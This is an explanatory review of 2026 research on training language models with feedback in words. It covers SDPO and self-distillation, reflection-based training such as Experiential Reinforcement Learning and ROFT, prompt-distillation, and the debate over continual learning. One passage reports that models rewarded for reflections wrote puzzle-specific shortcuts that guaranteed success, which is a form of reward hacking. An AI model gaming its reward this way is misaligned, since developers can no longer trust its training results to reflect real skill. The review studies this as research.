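The evidence so far suggests that feedback in words can't yet replace a single score. Training on feedback in words can teach a model its practice tasks faster than a pass/fail score does. But in the most careful test to date, it made models no better at new programming problems, and training on one science usually made a model worse at the others.

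The lessons in the previous section stayed in the context, whereas the methods here use feedback to change the model's weights. When a program fails, the feedback often includes details, such as a division by zero on line 73 and the input that caused it, but RLVR reduces all of this to a score of 0.

### The model as its own teacher

In January 2026 Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). It works like this:

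1. The model attempts a task, and a checker returns feedback, such as an error message.
2. The same model gets the task again with the feedback in its context. If another attempt in the group succeeded, the context includes that too.
3. The model doesn't write a new answer. It rereads the old one and computes, at each token, how likely it now finds each possible next token.
4. Training moves the probabilities that the model gives without the feedback towards those it gives with it.

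The model without the feedback is the "student", and the model with it is the "teacher". In symbols, training minimises

L = Σ KL( p(· | x, y) ‖ p(· | x, f, y) )

where x is the task, f is the feedback and y is the part of the attempt written so far. The sum runs over all the tokens in the attempt. KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when they are identical. Training changes only the student's side. Otherwise the model could also lower the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

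The change from GRPO is in the advantage. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the two are

GRPO: A = reward − group mean

SDPO: A(token) = log [ p(token, with feedback) / p(token, without feedback) ]

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, while SDPO can give each token a different one. SDPO also assigns advantages to tokens that the model could have written but didn't.

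Hübotter and colleagues give the example of a model asked for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model wrote "range(1, n + 1)", which includes n because Python's range stops just before its second number. The feedback was "Don't include n." When the model reread its answer after this feedback, its probabilities barely changed except where the range had to end earlier.

Suppose the model gave the plus sign a probability of 0.9 when writing the program and 0.1 after reading the feedback. The plus sign then gets an advantage of log(0.1/0.9), or −2.2. A closing bracket in the same place would fix the program, and its probability might rise from 0.05 to 0.8, for an advantage of +2.8. The word "return" was almost certain both times, so its advantage is about zero.

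The extra step takes little time, because a model can reread a whole text at once but has to write one token at a time. SDPO can also work with a checker that returns only pass or fail, by using a successful attempt as feedback on the failed ones.

### The first results

On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems, SDPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 27.9 to 48.8 percent, compared with 41.2 percent for an improved version of GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. On science questions and tool use, where the checker returned only pass or fail, SDPO averaged 70.2 percent and GRPO 66.6. SDPO's answers were less than a third as long as GRPO's on average.

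Part of SDPO's gain came from the feedback itself and part from assigning credit to individual tokens. When the team averaged SDPO's advantages into one number per attempt, the method did worse than the full version but still beat GRPO. The gain also depended on the model being good enough to use the feedback. SDPO beat GRPO only slightly on the smallest Qwen3 models, and a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights did worse with SDPO than with GRPO.

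### What happened on new problems

The programming test had a serious weakness because Hübotter and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same 131 problems. They did hold back half of each problem's test cases from training, then used all of them in the evaluation.

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment in October 2026 with half of the problems kept out of training. They trained three models for 200 steps, four times each. These are the changes in accuracy on the unseen problems, in percentage points:

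| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

On the problems it had practised, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 23.1 points with the test cases used in training and by 18.4 points with new ones. This suggests the model had learned to solve those particular problems, not just to pass particular tests. Holding back test cases had not exposed the weakness because a program that passes half of a problem's tests is usually correct and passes the rest.

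GRPO's gains were also mostly limited to the practised problems. It improved Qwen3-8B by about 25 points on those and only 3.7 on the new ones. Each half had about 65 problems, so GRPO's gains on new problems amount to two or three more solved, and SDPO's half-point loss on Qwen3-14B is within the noise. SDPO's 9.9-point loss on Olmo is much harder to attribute to noise, and its large gains on practised problems did not carry over to new ones in any of the three models.

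SDPO did learn faster at first. After 80 steps, roughly where the original comparison stopped, it was ahead on the practised problems in all three models. By 200 steps, GRPO had overtaken it in both Qwen3 models. The team also counted structurally different programs among eight attempts at each practised problem, and models trained with SDPO produced fewer of them than models trained with GRPO. That is a drawback for anyone who relies on repeated attempts, since they help less when they all take the same approach.

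The science and tool-use tests did not reuse training questions, but they covered only the subject of the training. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one subject at a time and tested it on all five:

| Trained on | Same subject: SDPO | Same subject: GRPO | Other subjects: SDPO | Other subjects: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 52.5% | 51.0% | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | 77.7% | 68.9% | −16.6 | +1.6 |
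| Materials science | 73.5% | 76.2% | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | 73.1% | 72.4% | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | 53.5% | 66.3% | +0.9 | −2.1 |

The last two columns give the average change in points on the other four subjects. In the trained subject, SDPO did clearly better in chemistry, GRPO did clearly better in tool use, and the two were about level in the rest. But training with SDPO on any of the sciences made the model much worse at the other subjects. Hübotter and colleagues had found little forgetting, but they had trained on programming and tested on general knowledge, following instructions and writing.

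### When the answer makes no difference

Adhinarta and colleagues also examined a related method, On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), in which the teacher sees a worked solution to each mathematics problem. Qwen3 models can either think at length before answering or answer directly. In the original experiments, the student answered directly, while the teacher had both the worked solution and thinking switched on. The team separated the effects of these two advantages.

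Qwen3-8B's average direct-answer score on three competition tests rose from 19.3 to 33.1 percent when the teacher had the right solution in its context. It rose to 33.2 percent when the teacher had the solution to a different problem, and to 44.6 percent when the teacher had no solution. When thinking was switched off in the teacher, the scores hardly changed, whatever solution it was given. The student had learned to think at length in a mode meant for direct answers. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) likewise argues that such teachers work by switching on thinking.

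### Which way the updates point

To see why the gains didn't carry over, Adhinarta and colleagues compared the updates themselves. Each update is a direction, a list of how much to raise or lower every weight. The team used GRPO on held-out problems to estimate the direction that would raise the reward there. They then measured how closely each method's update on the training problems pointed the same way. Cosine similarity, their measure, is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. For a very small step,

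change in held-out reward ≈ step size × (held-out direction · update)

A positive similarity therefore means that the step helps on new problems, and a negative one means that it hurts.

On programming, GRPO's similarity was +0.12 for Qwen3-8B, +0.07 for Qwen3-14B and +0.42 for Olmo. SDPO's was −0.17, +0.01 and +0.06 for the same three models. SDPO's updates hardly varied from run to run, while GRPO's varied a great deal. Scoring every token therefore removed most of the noise, as intended, but the steadier signal did not point towards better performance on new problems.

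The conflict would disappear with an ideal teacher that raised the probability of every successful attempt the student could make by the same factor and otherwise left the student's preferences unchanged. The team proves that imitating this teacher moves the student in exactly the direction that raises its expected reward fastest. A model with an error message or a solution in its context is evidently a different sort of teacher. It may prefer one correct program to another because the first resembles the text in its context.

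The test measures only a tiny first step from the untrained model, while training takes hundreds of larger steps, so a negative similarity is a poor predictor of where training ends up. On the Qwen3 models, every version of OPSD had a negative similarity to the held-out direction, including the one that raised Qwen3-8B's score from 19.3 to 44.6 percent.

### A teacher without doubts

Another explanation is that the student may stop checking its work because it copies a model that has the answer in its context. That model doesn't need to hesitate, so it writes short, confident solutions, but the student has to solve the problem without the answer.

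Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured the change with a 7-billion-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek. They chose 100 mathematics problems that the model sometimes solved and counted ten words that express doubt, among them "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check". Without a solution in its context, the model wrote about 13,000 tokens per problem, including 183 doubt words. With a full solution in its context, it wrote about 1,900 tokens, including nine doubt words. Per token, the doubt words were about a third as frequent.

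The team then fine-tuned the model on 800 answers of each kind, all of them correct. Before training, the model scored 54.8 percent on the 2024 AIME. Its score fell to 51.0 percent after training on the answers it had written without help, and to 20.2 percent after training on the confident answers.

SDPO had a similar effect. After SDPO training on about 14,000 mathematics problems, the same model scored about 40 percent lower on the AIME, while GRPO improved its score slightly. The drop was smaller when the teacher was given only the final write-up of a solution, without the long reasoning behind it. Updating the teacher during training made the drop larger, because the student's growing confidence carried over to the teacher, which became even more confident.

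To test whether losing the doubt words caused the decline, Kim and colleagues penalised those words during ordinary GRPO training, even in correct attempts. The model's answers got shorter and its performance fell, though less than with SDPO. This is good evidence that the words, or the checking that follows them, matter. But the model also reasoned less overall, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of losing the words from that of shorter reasoning.

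The same study suggests that SDPO looked so good at first because it was trained on a narrow range of problems. With 128 or fewer mathematics problems, it quickly reached high training scores with much shorter answers, but with 512 it fell behind GRPO. The original experiments used chemistry questions of only six main types and a set of 131 programming problems. Hesitation rarely helps a model on familiar types of question, but it gives the model a chance to notice mistakes on unfamiliar ones.

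### Proposed repairs

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) traces the problem to SDPO's loss. It proves that imitating a better teacher can make a student worse, with an example that has three possible answers: excellent (worth 1), mediocre (0.5) and bad (0).

Suppose the student gives the excellent, mediocre and bad answers 5, 70 and 25 percent of the time, and the teacher gives them 70, 5 and 25 percent of the time. The teacher's average reward is 0.725 and the student's is 0.40. SDPO adjusts each answer according to the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The mediocre answer gets a large penalty, and the other two gain the probability it loses. Much of that goes to the bad answer, because the student gives it five times as often as the excellent one. After a small idealised step, the student's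 probabilities are about 8, 63 and 29 percent, and its average reward has fallen to 0.39. The bad answer has become more common, even though the teacher gives it no more often than the student originally did.

The team's method, DistIL, uses a different loss, cross-entropy, which moves the student directly towards the teacher's probabilities. Moving a tenth of the way gives probabilities of 11.5, 63.5 and 25 percent and raises the reward to 0.43. DistIL also changes how early tokens get credit. SDPO treats the text so far as given, so it doesn't penalize a bad choice of approach for the problems it causes much later in the text. DistIL passes later differences between teacher and student back to the tokens that led to them.

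On LiveCodeBench, DistIL scored 48.2 percent, SDPO 46.7 and GRPO 40.5, but this test followed SDPO's set-up and so reused the training problems. The mathematics results are more informative because the team trained on 738 very hard problems and tested on separate competitions. DistIL, whose teacher saw correct solutions, raised a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model from 50.3 to 55.3 percent on the 2025 AIME and an 8-billion-weight one from 66.9 to 71.1. However, each result is the best from the first 100 steps, which makes any method that gets worse later look better than it is. The choice of training problems also made it impossible for GRPO to learn anything, because all its attempts failed.

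Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, found a different fault. SDPO also rewards tokens that have little to do with the task, such as the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently". Their correction, CREDIT, checks how likely the teacher would find the same token if the task were replaced by another one from the batch:

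A(token) = SDPO's advantage − 0.1 × log p(token, with feedback but another task)

Stock phrases are likely in any task, so they get less credit than tokens that fit only the current one. Across science and tool use, CREDIT beat SDPO by 1.0 point on Qwen3-8B, which is well within the uncertainty, and by 4.4 points on Olmo. It added only about 1 percent to the training time. On LiveCodeBench it led SDPO by 1.7 points, again on problems the model had practised. Neither repair has results on Adhinarta and colleagues' split, and neither directly restores the lost doubt.

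### Wrong solutions that still teach

If the content of the solution matters so little, the solution may not have to be correct. In November 2026, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues tested this in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*. They took reasoning from a larger model, using only problems for which it had produced both a correct and an incorrect solution. They then trained 4-billion-weight Qwen3 models by self-distillation, with either the correct or the incorrect solutions in the teacher's context.

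On written mathematics, correct and incorrect solutions each raised the average score by 1.95 points. On problems with images, correct solutions raised it by 3.69 points and incorrect ones by 2.98. The small model's own correct solutions added only about one point, so the quality of the reasoning seems to matter more than whether the final answer is correct.

The team compared how different solutions pushed the student's tokens. On image problems, the pushes from a correct and an incorrect solution had a cosine similarity of 0.72, almost as high as the 0.77 for two correct ones. The similarity was only 0.34 for a solution to a different problem, so the content did have some effect here. The correct and incorrect solutions differed mostly near the end, where the answer appears, and the answer made up only about 2 percent of the tokens.

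The wrong solutions were probably nearly correct, because the larger model could solve all of these problems. The team also cut off the student's attempts at 1,024 tokens, and 69 percent of them hit that limit before stating an answer, so a wrong answer had little chance to do harm. The result is encouraging for developers who have expert reasoning but no way to check it, though it doesn't show that a model can learn from reasoning that is badly wrong.

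### Where feedback in words still helps

In the original SDPO work, Hübotter and colleagues also used the method to search for a solution to a single hard problem, training the model on feedback from each batch of failures. This result doesn't depend on new problems. They tested the approach on nine programming problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved in 64 attempts, where an outcome reward doesn't help until the first success.

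Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53 percent of runs. Plain retrying succeeded in 42 percent, and keeping the feedback in the context succeeded in 36 percent, perhaps because the context filled up and the oldest feedback was dropped. SDPO also solved one problem, after 321 attempts, that neither of the other methods solved. The comparison covered only nine problems and excluded any that all three methods failed. The later findings about new problems don't count against this use of SDPO, because it requires specialising in one problem.

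Training can also combine the score with feedback in words. Hübotter and colleagues tried a weighted mixture of the GRPO and SDPO advantages. It helped their smallest model and slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one, but they measured this on problems the models had trained on. Adhinarta and colleagues did not include newer methods that use GRPO's reward to determine whether an attempt was good and the teacher only to set how much each token counts. It is not yet known whether those methods do better on new problems.

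Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, also keep the reward. They consider critiques that are available in training but not when people use the model. The obvious approach, rewarding the model for one try before it reads a critique and another try after, improved the second try but hardly the first, because the model learned to use critiques rather than to answer well without them.

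Their first remedy trains the model to produce the successful second try straight from the original task. How much the model learns depends on the baseline subtracted from each try's score. Suppose two of eight first tries succeed, and all eight second tries do. If the baseline is the average score of the second tries, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Using the average score of the first tries instead gives each second try an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

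Their second remedy trains the model to predict the critique itself, which gives a training signal at every token of the critique even when the attempt failed. Both remedies beat ordinary GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. A model trained the second way can also critique and revise its own answer when no outside critique is available.

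## Can a model be trained on its own reflections?

Small models, at least, can be trained on their own reflections. In experiments published in 2026, models wrote reflections on their attempts, trained on those reflections or their results, and then did better with no reflection in their context. The advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning was very large in one puzzle game. On real programming tasks, it was small enough that it could have been due to chance, though training was much faster.

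SDPO also trains a model on feedback, but unlike the methods below, it doesn't require the model to write an explanation of what went wrong.

### Attempt, reflect, try again

In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (February 2026), Shi, Chen and colleagues built a training loop modelled on Kolb's learning cycle. It also resembles Karpathy's sketch:

1. The model attempts a task and gets a reward and some feedback in words.
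2. If the attempt falls short of full marks, the model writes a reflection on how to improve. Its context includes the task, the attempt, the feedback and a stored reflection that worked earlier.
3. The model tries again with the new reflection in its context.
4. The reward for the second attempt also counts as the reward for the reflection. GRPO then updates the weights using the first attempt, the reflection and the second attempt.
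5. If the second attempt earned a reward, further training makes the model more likely to give that answer when it sees only the task.

The last step minimises

L = −log p(y₂ | x)

where x is the task and y₂ is the second attempt. The model wrote y₂ with a reflection in its context, but p is the probability it gives to y₂ without one. This is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own corrected work, and it does the job of the step that Karpathy compared to sleep.

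The second attempts can also provide a training signal when the first attempts don't. If all five first attempts at a puzzle fail, every advantage is zero, so GRPO gets no signal from them. If two of the five second attempts then succeed, their rewards differ from the rest, and training makes the two reflections that led to them more likely. The model therefore learns to write useful reflections as well as to solve puzzles.

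Karpathy wanted models to review what went well too. Shi and colleagues tried this, but training became unstable. The model sometimes wrote shortcuts that guaranteed success on the puzzle it had just seen but were useless for any other. Rewarding a reflection for results on the same puzzle encourages the model to give away the solution, so the team limited reflection to attempts that had not fully succeeded.

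### Puzzles with hidden rules

The team used two games and a search task. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target. In FrozenLake, the player crosses a grid without falling into a hole. Both games allowed eight moves and gave a reward only for success. The model was not given the rules, and letters replaced the usual symbols, so it had to learn, for example, that "E" was a wall. The search task, HotpotQA, gave partial reward for a partly correct answer.

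These are the average final rewards, out of 1:

| Task and model | RLVR | Retry without a written reflection | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Sokoban, Olmo-3-7B | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| FrozenLake, Qwen3-4B | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| FrozenLake, Olmo-3-7B | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| HotpotQA, Olmo-3-7B | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

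Reflection is well suited to learning hidden rules because a rule fits in a sentence and applies to every puzzle. The Sokoban program reports in words when a move has no effect, probably because the player hit a wall. A model that reviews a few such messages can work out what "E" means and apply it afterward, whereas RLVR can't learn until an attempt succeeds. Shi and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on HotpotQA to its having few hidden rules to discover and to its partial rewards, which already give RLVR a signal to learn from.

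A developer who knew the rules of Sokoban could put them in the prompt, so the jump from 0.06 to 0.87 is most relevant to jobs whose rules nobody has written down. The size of the gain also depended heavily on the model. Olmo, trained the same way on the same puzzles, reached only 0.20.

Extra computing power probably doesn't explain the results. RLVR got ten attempts per task. Shi and colleagues write in one place that their method got five first attempts and five second attempts, and in another that it got four of each. The lower figure would leave some room for the computing power used to write reflections. Either way, the method made no more attempts than RLVR, and it was also ahead when the team plotted scores against training time.

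The middle column of the table shows results for a version without reflection, which separates the effect of reflecting from that of trying again. The model saw its whole first attempt and a general instruction to do better, but wrote no reflection. This version accounted for 53 of the 81 points Qwen gained on Sokoban. On FrozenLake, however, it scored well below RLVR with Qwen, and only the version with reflections outperformed RLVR.

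The stored reflections mattered less. Without them, Qwen's FrozenLake score fell to 0.86, no better than RLVR, while Olmo's Sokoban score rose from 0.20 to 0.24. Shi and colleagues suspect that a model that reflects badly fills its store with early mistakes. But each game had only 100 test puzzles, so a difference of 0.04 may be due to chance.

### Training only on the explanation

Experiential Reinforcement Learning rewards the attempts as well as the reflections, so it can't show what training on reflections alone would do. In September 2026, Light, Cui and colleagues at Microsoft Research and several universities tested this in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, using a method they call Retrospection-Only Fine-Tuning (ROFT).

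An agent tries to fix a fault in a real software project. The same model then reads a shortened record of the attempt and writes four separate explanations of it. Training minimises

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(yⱼ | h, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

where h is the record, yⱼ is the j-th token of an explanation, and the sum runs over all T tokens in a batch of explanations. This is the same loss as in pretraining, except that only the explanations count. Training never directly makes an action more or less likely. The model then attempts new tasks without seeing any of its explanations, so any benefit has to come through the weights.

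The agent is prompted to write a short paragraph in which it names an important assumption, gives the evidence for or against it, corrects it if necessary and describes when the lesson applies. In one example, a programming library crashed when a user's database had a column called "session", because the library had a parameter with the same name. The agent renamed the parameter in one function but missed another with the same clash, and the tests failed. In its explanation, the agent identified the function it had missed and recommended checking related functions.

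Light and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 767 programming problems, then tested it on SWE-bench Verified. Before this training, the model solved 44.2 percent of the 500 tasks. After 20 updates with ROFT it solved 49.2 percent, compared with 48.0 percent after 40 updates with GRPO. The two methods differ by six tasks, which could easily be chance.

The difference in speed is more convincing. ROFT reached 49.0 percent after ten updates and 1.3 hours, while GRPO's 40 updates took 8.3 hours on the same number of chips. With more training, GRPO's score fell to 46.0 percent. On a model with 9 billion weights, ROFT scored 58.8 percent and GRPO 55.8 after 20 updates each, and ROFT took about a third of the time.

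Light and colleagues report two conflicting scores for ROFT on the harder SWE-bench Pro. The abstract gives 26.8 percent, while the detailed results list 212 of 731 tasks solved, which is 29.0 percent. The second figure is more likely to be right because it comes with a task count. GRPO solved 185 tasks, or 25.3 percent, so ROFT's lead is 27 tasks by the detailed results but only 11 by the abstract.

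A comparison with a simpler method raises doubts about how much the explanations add. Light and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on its own attempts, both good and bad, without explanations, and it solved 47.0 percent of SWE-bench Verified. Those attempts were a fixed set, generated by the model before fine-tuning. ROFT with a similarly fixed set reached 48.0 percent, a difference of five tasks out of 500. Much of the improvement may therefore come from training on almost anything the model writes about these problems.

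The team's own version of Experiential Reinforcement Learning scored 45.6 percent, barely above the untrained model. Programming tasks come with written descriptions and familiar tools, so there may have been fewer hidden rules to discover.

### Does explaining assign credit?

Karpathy complained that an outcome reward reinforces the wrong turns in a successful attempt. Light and colleagues checked whether explanations avoid this. They had GPT-6 Astra label 14,200 steps from the untrained model's attempts as correct or incorrect, then measured how training changed the probability of each step.

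After ten updates, ROFT had raised the probability of 32 percent of the correct steps and 21 percent of the incorrect ones. GRPO had raised 44 percent of the correct steps and 45 percent of the incorrect ones, so at that point it was not distinguishing between them. By update 40, the gap between correct and incorrect steps was 10 points for ROFT and 2 for GRPO.

This is some of the most direct evidence for Karpathy's complaint, although nobody independently checked the labels. It is puzzling that better credit assignment led to such a small lead on the test. Perhaps many of the steps ROFT encouraged were correct but made no difference to the outcome.

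The content of the explanations also affected how the model solved tasks. In another run, the model was prompted after each success to explain how it could have solved the task more directly. Around the tenth update, its attempts were about 12 percent shorter than in the standard run, even though there was no penalty for length. Its success rate on the training problems was also slightly lower, at 58.4 percent compared with 61.6 percent, so the model may have skipped some useful checks.

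### How much the model knew about its results

Light and colleagues' description of the method as working "without using a verifier" needs some qualification. In the main run, before writing each explanation, the model saw whether its solution had passed the final tests, along with up to 3,000 characters of test output. The pass or fail result influenced what the model wrote, but did not decide how much each explanation counted in training.

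The team also ran a version that left out the verdict and the final test output. It solved 246 of the 500 tasks, the same number as the main run. The model could still see the results of any tests it had run during the attempt. This is good evidence that ROFT can work without a final verdict when the task produces feedback along the way, as programming does. It is weaker evidence about writing an essay, where the model has no tests to run.

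A verifier also helped to choose the training problems. The team kept only problems that the untrained model had solved at least once and failed at least once in three attempts. They did this because GRPO needs mixed results, but it also gave ROFT problems of suitable difficulty. Someone without a verifier would need another way to find such problems.

### Tasks that failed every time

A model can explain a failure even if it has never succeeded at the task. Light and colleagues therefore trained a separate copy of a model on each of several tasks that the model had failed in all 64 attempts. After 40 updates, the success rate was 1.75 percent on one task and 3.29 percent on another. On a third, it peaked at 1.15 percent and then fell to 0.73 percent.

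Those rates are low enough that 64 failures don't prove the model started from zero. A model that could already solve a task 1.75 percent of the time would still have about a one in three chance of failing 64 times in a row. At 3.29 percent, the chance is about one in eight. The second task gives better evidence of learning because its success rate kept rising, reaching 4.49 percent after 60 updates.

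Each run used about 64 attempts per update, so 40 updates took more than 2,500 attempts. A fair comparison would give an untrained model the same number of attempts. Hübotter and colleagues made a similar comparison when they used SDPO to search for solutions to hard problems. ROFT has no such comparison, so its results show that a model can begin to succeed after training only on explanations of failure, but not that it succeeds sooner than it would by simply retrying.

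### Running out of things to say

Karpathy objected to this kind of training in his October 2025 interview, saying that models are "silently collapsed". His example, quoted by jessleao in *A case for the dreamers*, was that ChatGPT has only about three jokes. Each joke may be fine, but together they cover very little of what people find funny. Karpathy said that generating training text while keeping its variety, or entropy, is an unsolved research problem. Patel summarised the argument as the reason language models can't learn the way people do.

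The objection is related to model collapse. *The Collapse of GPT*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that collapse happens when training data no longer matches the real world, and the next model produces gibberish. A model that trains on its own reflections could collapse in a milder way, by practising the explanations it already tends to give until the unusual ones disappear.

A setting in ROFT could push in this direction. Light and colleagues sampled explanations at a "temperature" of 0.9, which makes a model's likely words even more likely. It raises each word's probability to the power 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and rescales the results. If each update made the model match its samples perfectly, the exponents would multiply, reaching about 8 after 20 updates. Odds of 60 to 40 between two words would then grow to more than 95 to 5. Real updates are much smaller, so the model's word choices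 would narrow more slowly.

The training record fits Karpathy's prediction. ROFT's average reward on the training problems peaked at 0.563 near update 18 and fell to 0.483 by update 40, while the explanations became less varied. Light and colleagues suggest that the explanations grew repetitive as the model returned to familiar problems, so it learned less from them. If so, this happened quickly, since by update 18 the training batches had contained only about 1,150 attempts, enough to go through the 767 problems one and a half times.

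This does not yet prove collapse, because the team did not test whether more varied explanations would have kept the gains going, and some other problem with the training could have caused the repetitive explanations. Cheng and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning also reduced the number of different strategies a model used, so narrowing is not specific to reflection. A useful test would be to give ROFT new problems throughout the run and check whether the peak came later.

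A stronger version of the objection is that self-training must eventually fail. Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* (2026) describes a mathematical argument that a statistical model can't keep improving without outside input. But ROFT gets outside input, because the agent runs real software and sees what happens. The argument would apply more directly to a model that reflected on its own reflections and never tried anything.

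Karpathy also thinks that people collapse as they age, and that adults "end up revisiting the same thoughts" (quoted in Miessler, 2025, *Humans Need Entropy*). His view implies that people can still learn despite some collapse. The practical question is how long a model can keep learning before its reflections contain nothing new.

### How much of a lesson reaches the weights

A lesson that helps a model when it is in the context may help less once it has been trained into the weights. In *P²O*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in a method they first published in March. The model attempts each mathematics problem six times, and a problem counts as hard if the model solves it at most once. GEPA then writes and tests prompts that help with the hard problems. The model attempts those problems again with the prompts, and GRPO trains it on the new attempts with the prompts removed.

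In one problem, the model had to find the radius of the smallest sphere that holds four spheres of radius 1. Without help, it put three on a flat surface and one on top, and got 1 + √2, or about 2.41. A GEPA prompt included advice to place objects at the corners of regular solids and a fact about the tetrahedron. With this prompt, the model found the correct answer, 1 + √6/2, or about 2.22.

When Qwen3-4B wrote its own prompts, P²O raised the model's average on six mathematics tests to 63.0 percent, compared with 54.9 percent for GRPO with the same number of attempts. With a second set of training problems, P²O reached 64.7 percent. GRPO reached 60.5 percent with six attempts per problem but only 56.4 percent with eight, so scores evidently vary by several points for reasons other than the method. But P²O also beat GRPO in the other four settings tested.

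Better prompts did not lead to a better model in a version of the experiment without one of P²O's safeguards. With prompts from Kimi K2, a much stronger model, the small model solved an average of 24.4 percent of a held-back set of hard problems, compared with 16.2 percent with its own prompts. After training, however, the model that had used Kimi K2's prompts averaged 57.9 percent on the six tests, while the one that had used its own averaged 64.2 percent.

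Lu and colleagues conclude that the small model's weights retained only "a fraction" of the benefit of the stronger model's prompts, because those prompts led it to reason in ways it could not yet manage without them. They did not measure the fraction, so this is their interpretation of the result. The result still suggests that a model can learn more from its own lessons than from better ones written by a stronger model.

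They also found that lessons need testing. When a single round of reflection replaced GEPA's repeated search, the trained models averaged 50.4 and 47.8 percent on the two sets of problems, well below GRPO. Experiential Reinforcement Learning tests each reflection by rewarding it only if the second attempt earns a reward. ROFT doesn't test its explanations, and the model trains on them even when they are wrong.

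### Leaving the experience in the context

The alternative is to skip training and keep the whole experience in the context. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, up to 20 tries at each problem in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Every earlier try stayed in the context, along with the feedback on it.

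When the models wrote their own feedback, they averaged 71.0 percent, compared with 66.8 percent when they saw only their earlier attempts. Feedback from an answer key or a set of tests raised the best average to 79.3 percent. These scores come from the best of the 20 rounds, which overstates how well every version performed, and in real use there is often no answer key. Most of the improvement came in the early rounds.

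Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse when its experience was condensed. It solved 60.0 percent of the 2025 AIME with its full history, 56.7 percent with one method of compressing it and 50.0 percent with another. That test has only 30 problems, but the order was the same on a set of programming tasks. A short explanation is also a compressed record of an attempt, so training on explanations may leave out useful details. Training does save the model from having to read a long history before every task.

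Models that started out better at a task tended to gain more from reviewing their work, but the training experiments all used small models. Shi and colleagues trained models with 4 and 7 billion weights on three tasks, Light and colleagues trained models with 4 and 9 billion on programming alone, and Lu and colleagues trained models with 4 and 8 billion on mathematics. Larger models might write better reflections and learn more from them. But they also succeed more often without help, so they would have fewer of the failures that gave reflection its biggest advantage in Sokoban.

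## Must a model go on learning after its release?

Much of the work companies want from AI may not require continual learning, meaning learning during use that makes lasting changes to the model. A model with fixed weights can learn a good deal about a new job by reading, and its developer can release a better version every few weeks. The case for continual learning is stronger for skills that are hard to write down and jobs that nobody can practice in advance. Nobody has publicly shown a large language model that keeps learning this way without losing older skills.

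### Learning in advance

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that models may not need to go on learning after release. He compared reinforcement learning with the early days of pretraining. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of text, mostly fiction, and the model did badly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 was trained on a much wider range of text from the web and could do things it hadn't been specifically trained to do. For example, it could continue a list of house sizes and prices by roughly working out how price depends on size.

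Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is broadening in the same way, from competition mathematics to programming and then to many other tasks. In his view, companies build practice environments for programs like Slack to make models more capable in general, and they don't need one for every program. He gives this answer to Patel's question of why anyone would train so many skills in advance if models will soon learn on the job.

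The model then learns the details of a job from its context. Amodei estimated that a person would need days or weeks to read a million words. His best example is programming, where a new engineer might take six months to learn a company's code, while a model can read the code before it starts. He said that users of Anthropic's coding agent rarely complain about its lack of experience at their company. He thought training and in-context learning together "may just be enough", but he wasn't sure, and Anthropic was also working on continual learning.

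OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki took a similar position in a spring 2026 interview, transcribed in Chiang's *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*. He said in-context learning had been the main reason for excitement about GPT-3 and for building larger models since. He called it much more data-efficient than reinforcement learning and expects it to keep improving.

If they are right, the inefficiency of training matters little, because a company pays for it once. Amodei also argues that the comparison with people is unfair, because evolution gave the human brain a great deal of structure before birth, while a model starts from random weights. Training therefore has to produce some of the structure that people are born with.

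The one-time cost of teaching a model a skill is easier to justify when many people need that skill. If the training costs $1 million, that is a tenth of a cent per session over a billion sessions, but $100 per session over 10,000. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had to decide whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a type of immune cell, and the researcher said that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel agreed, but pointed out that another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that the biologist would have another small task the next day.

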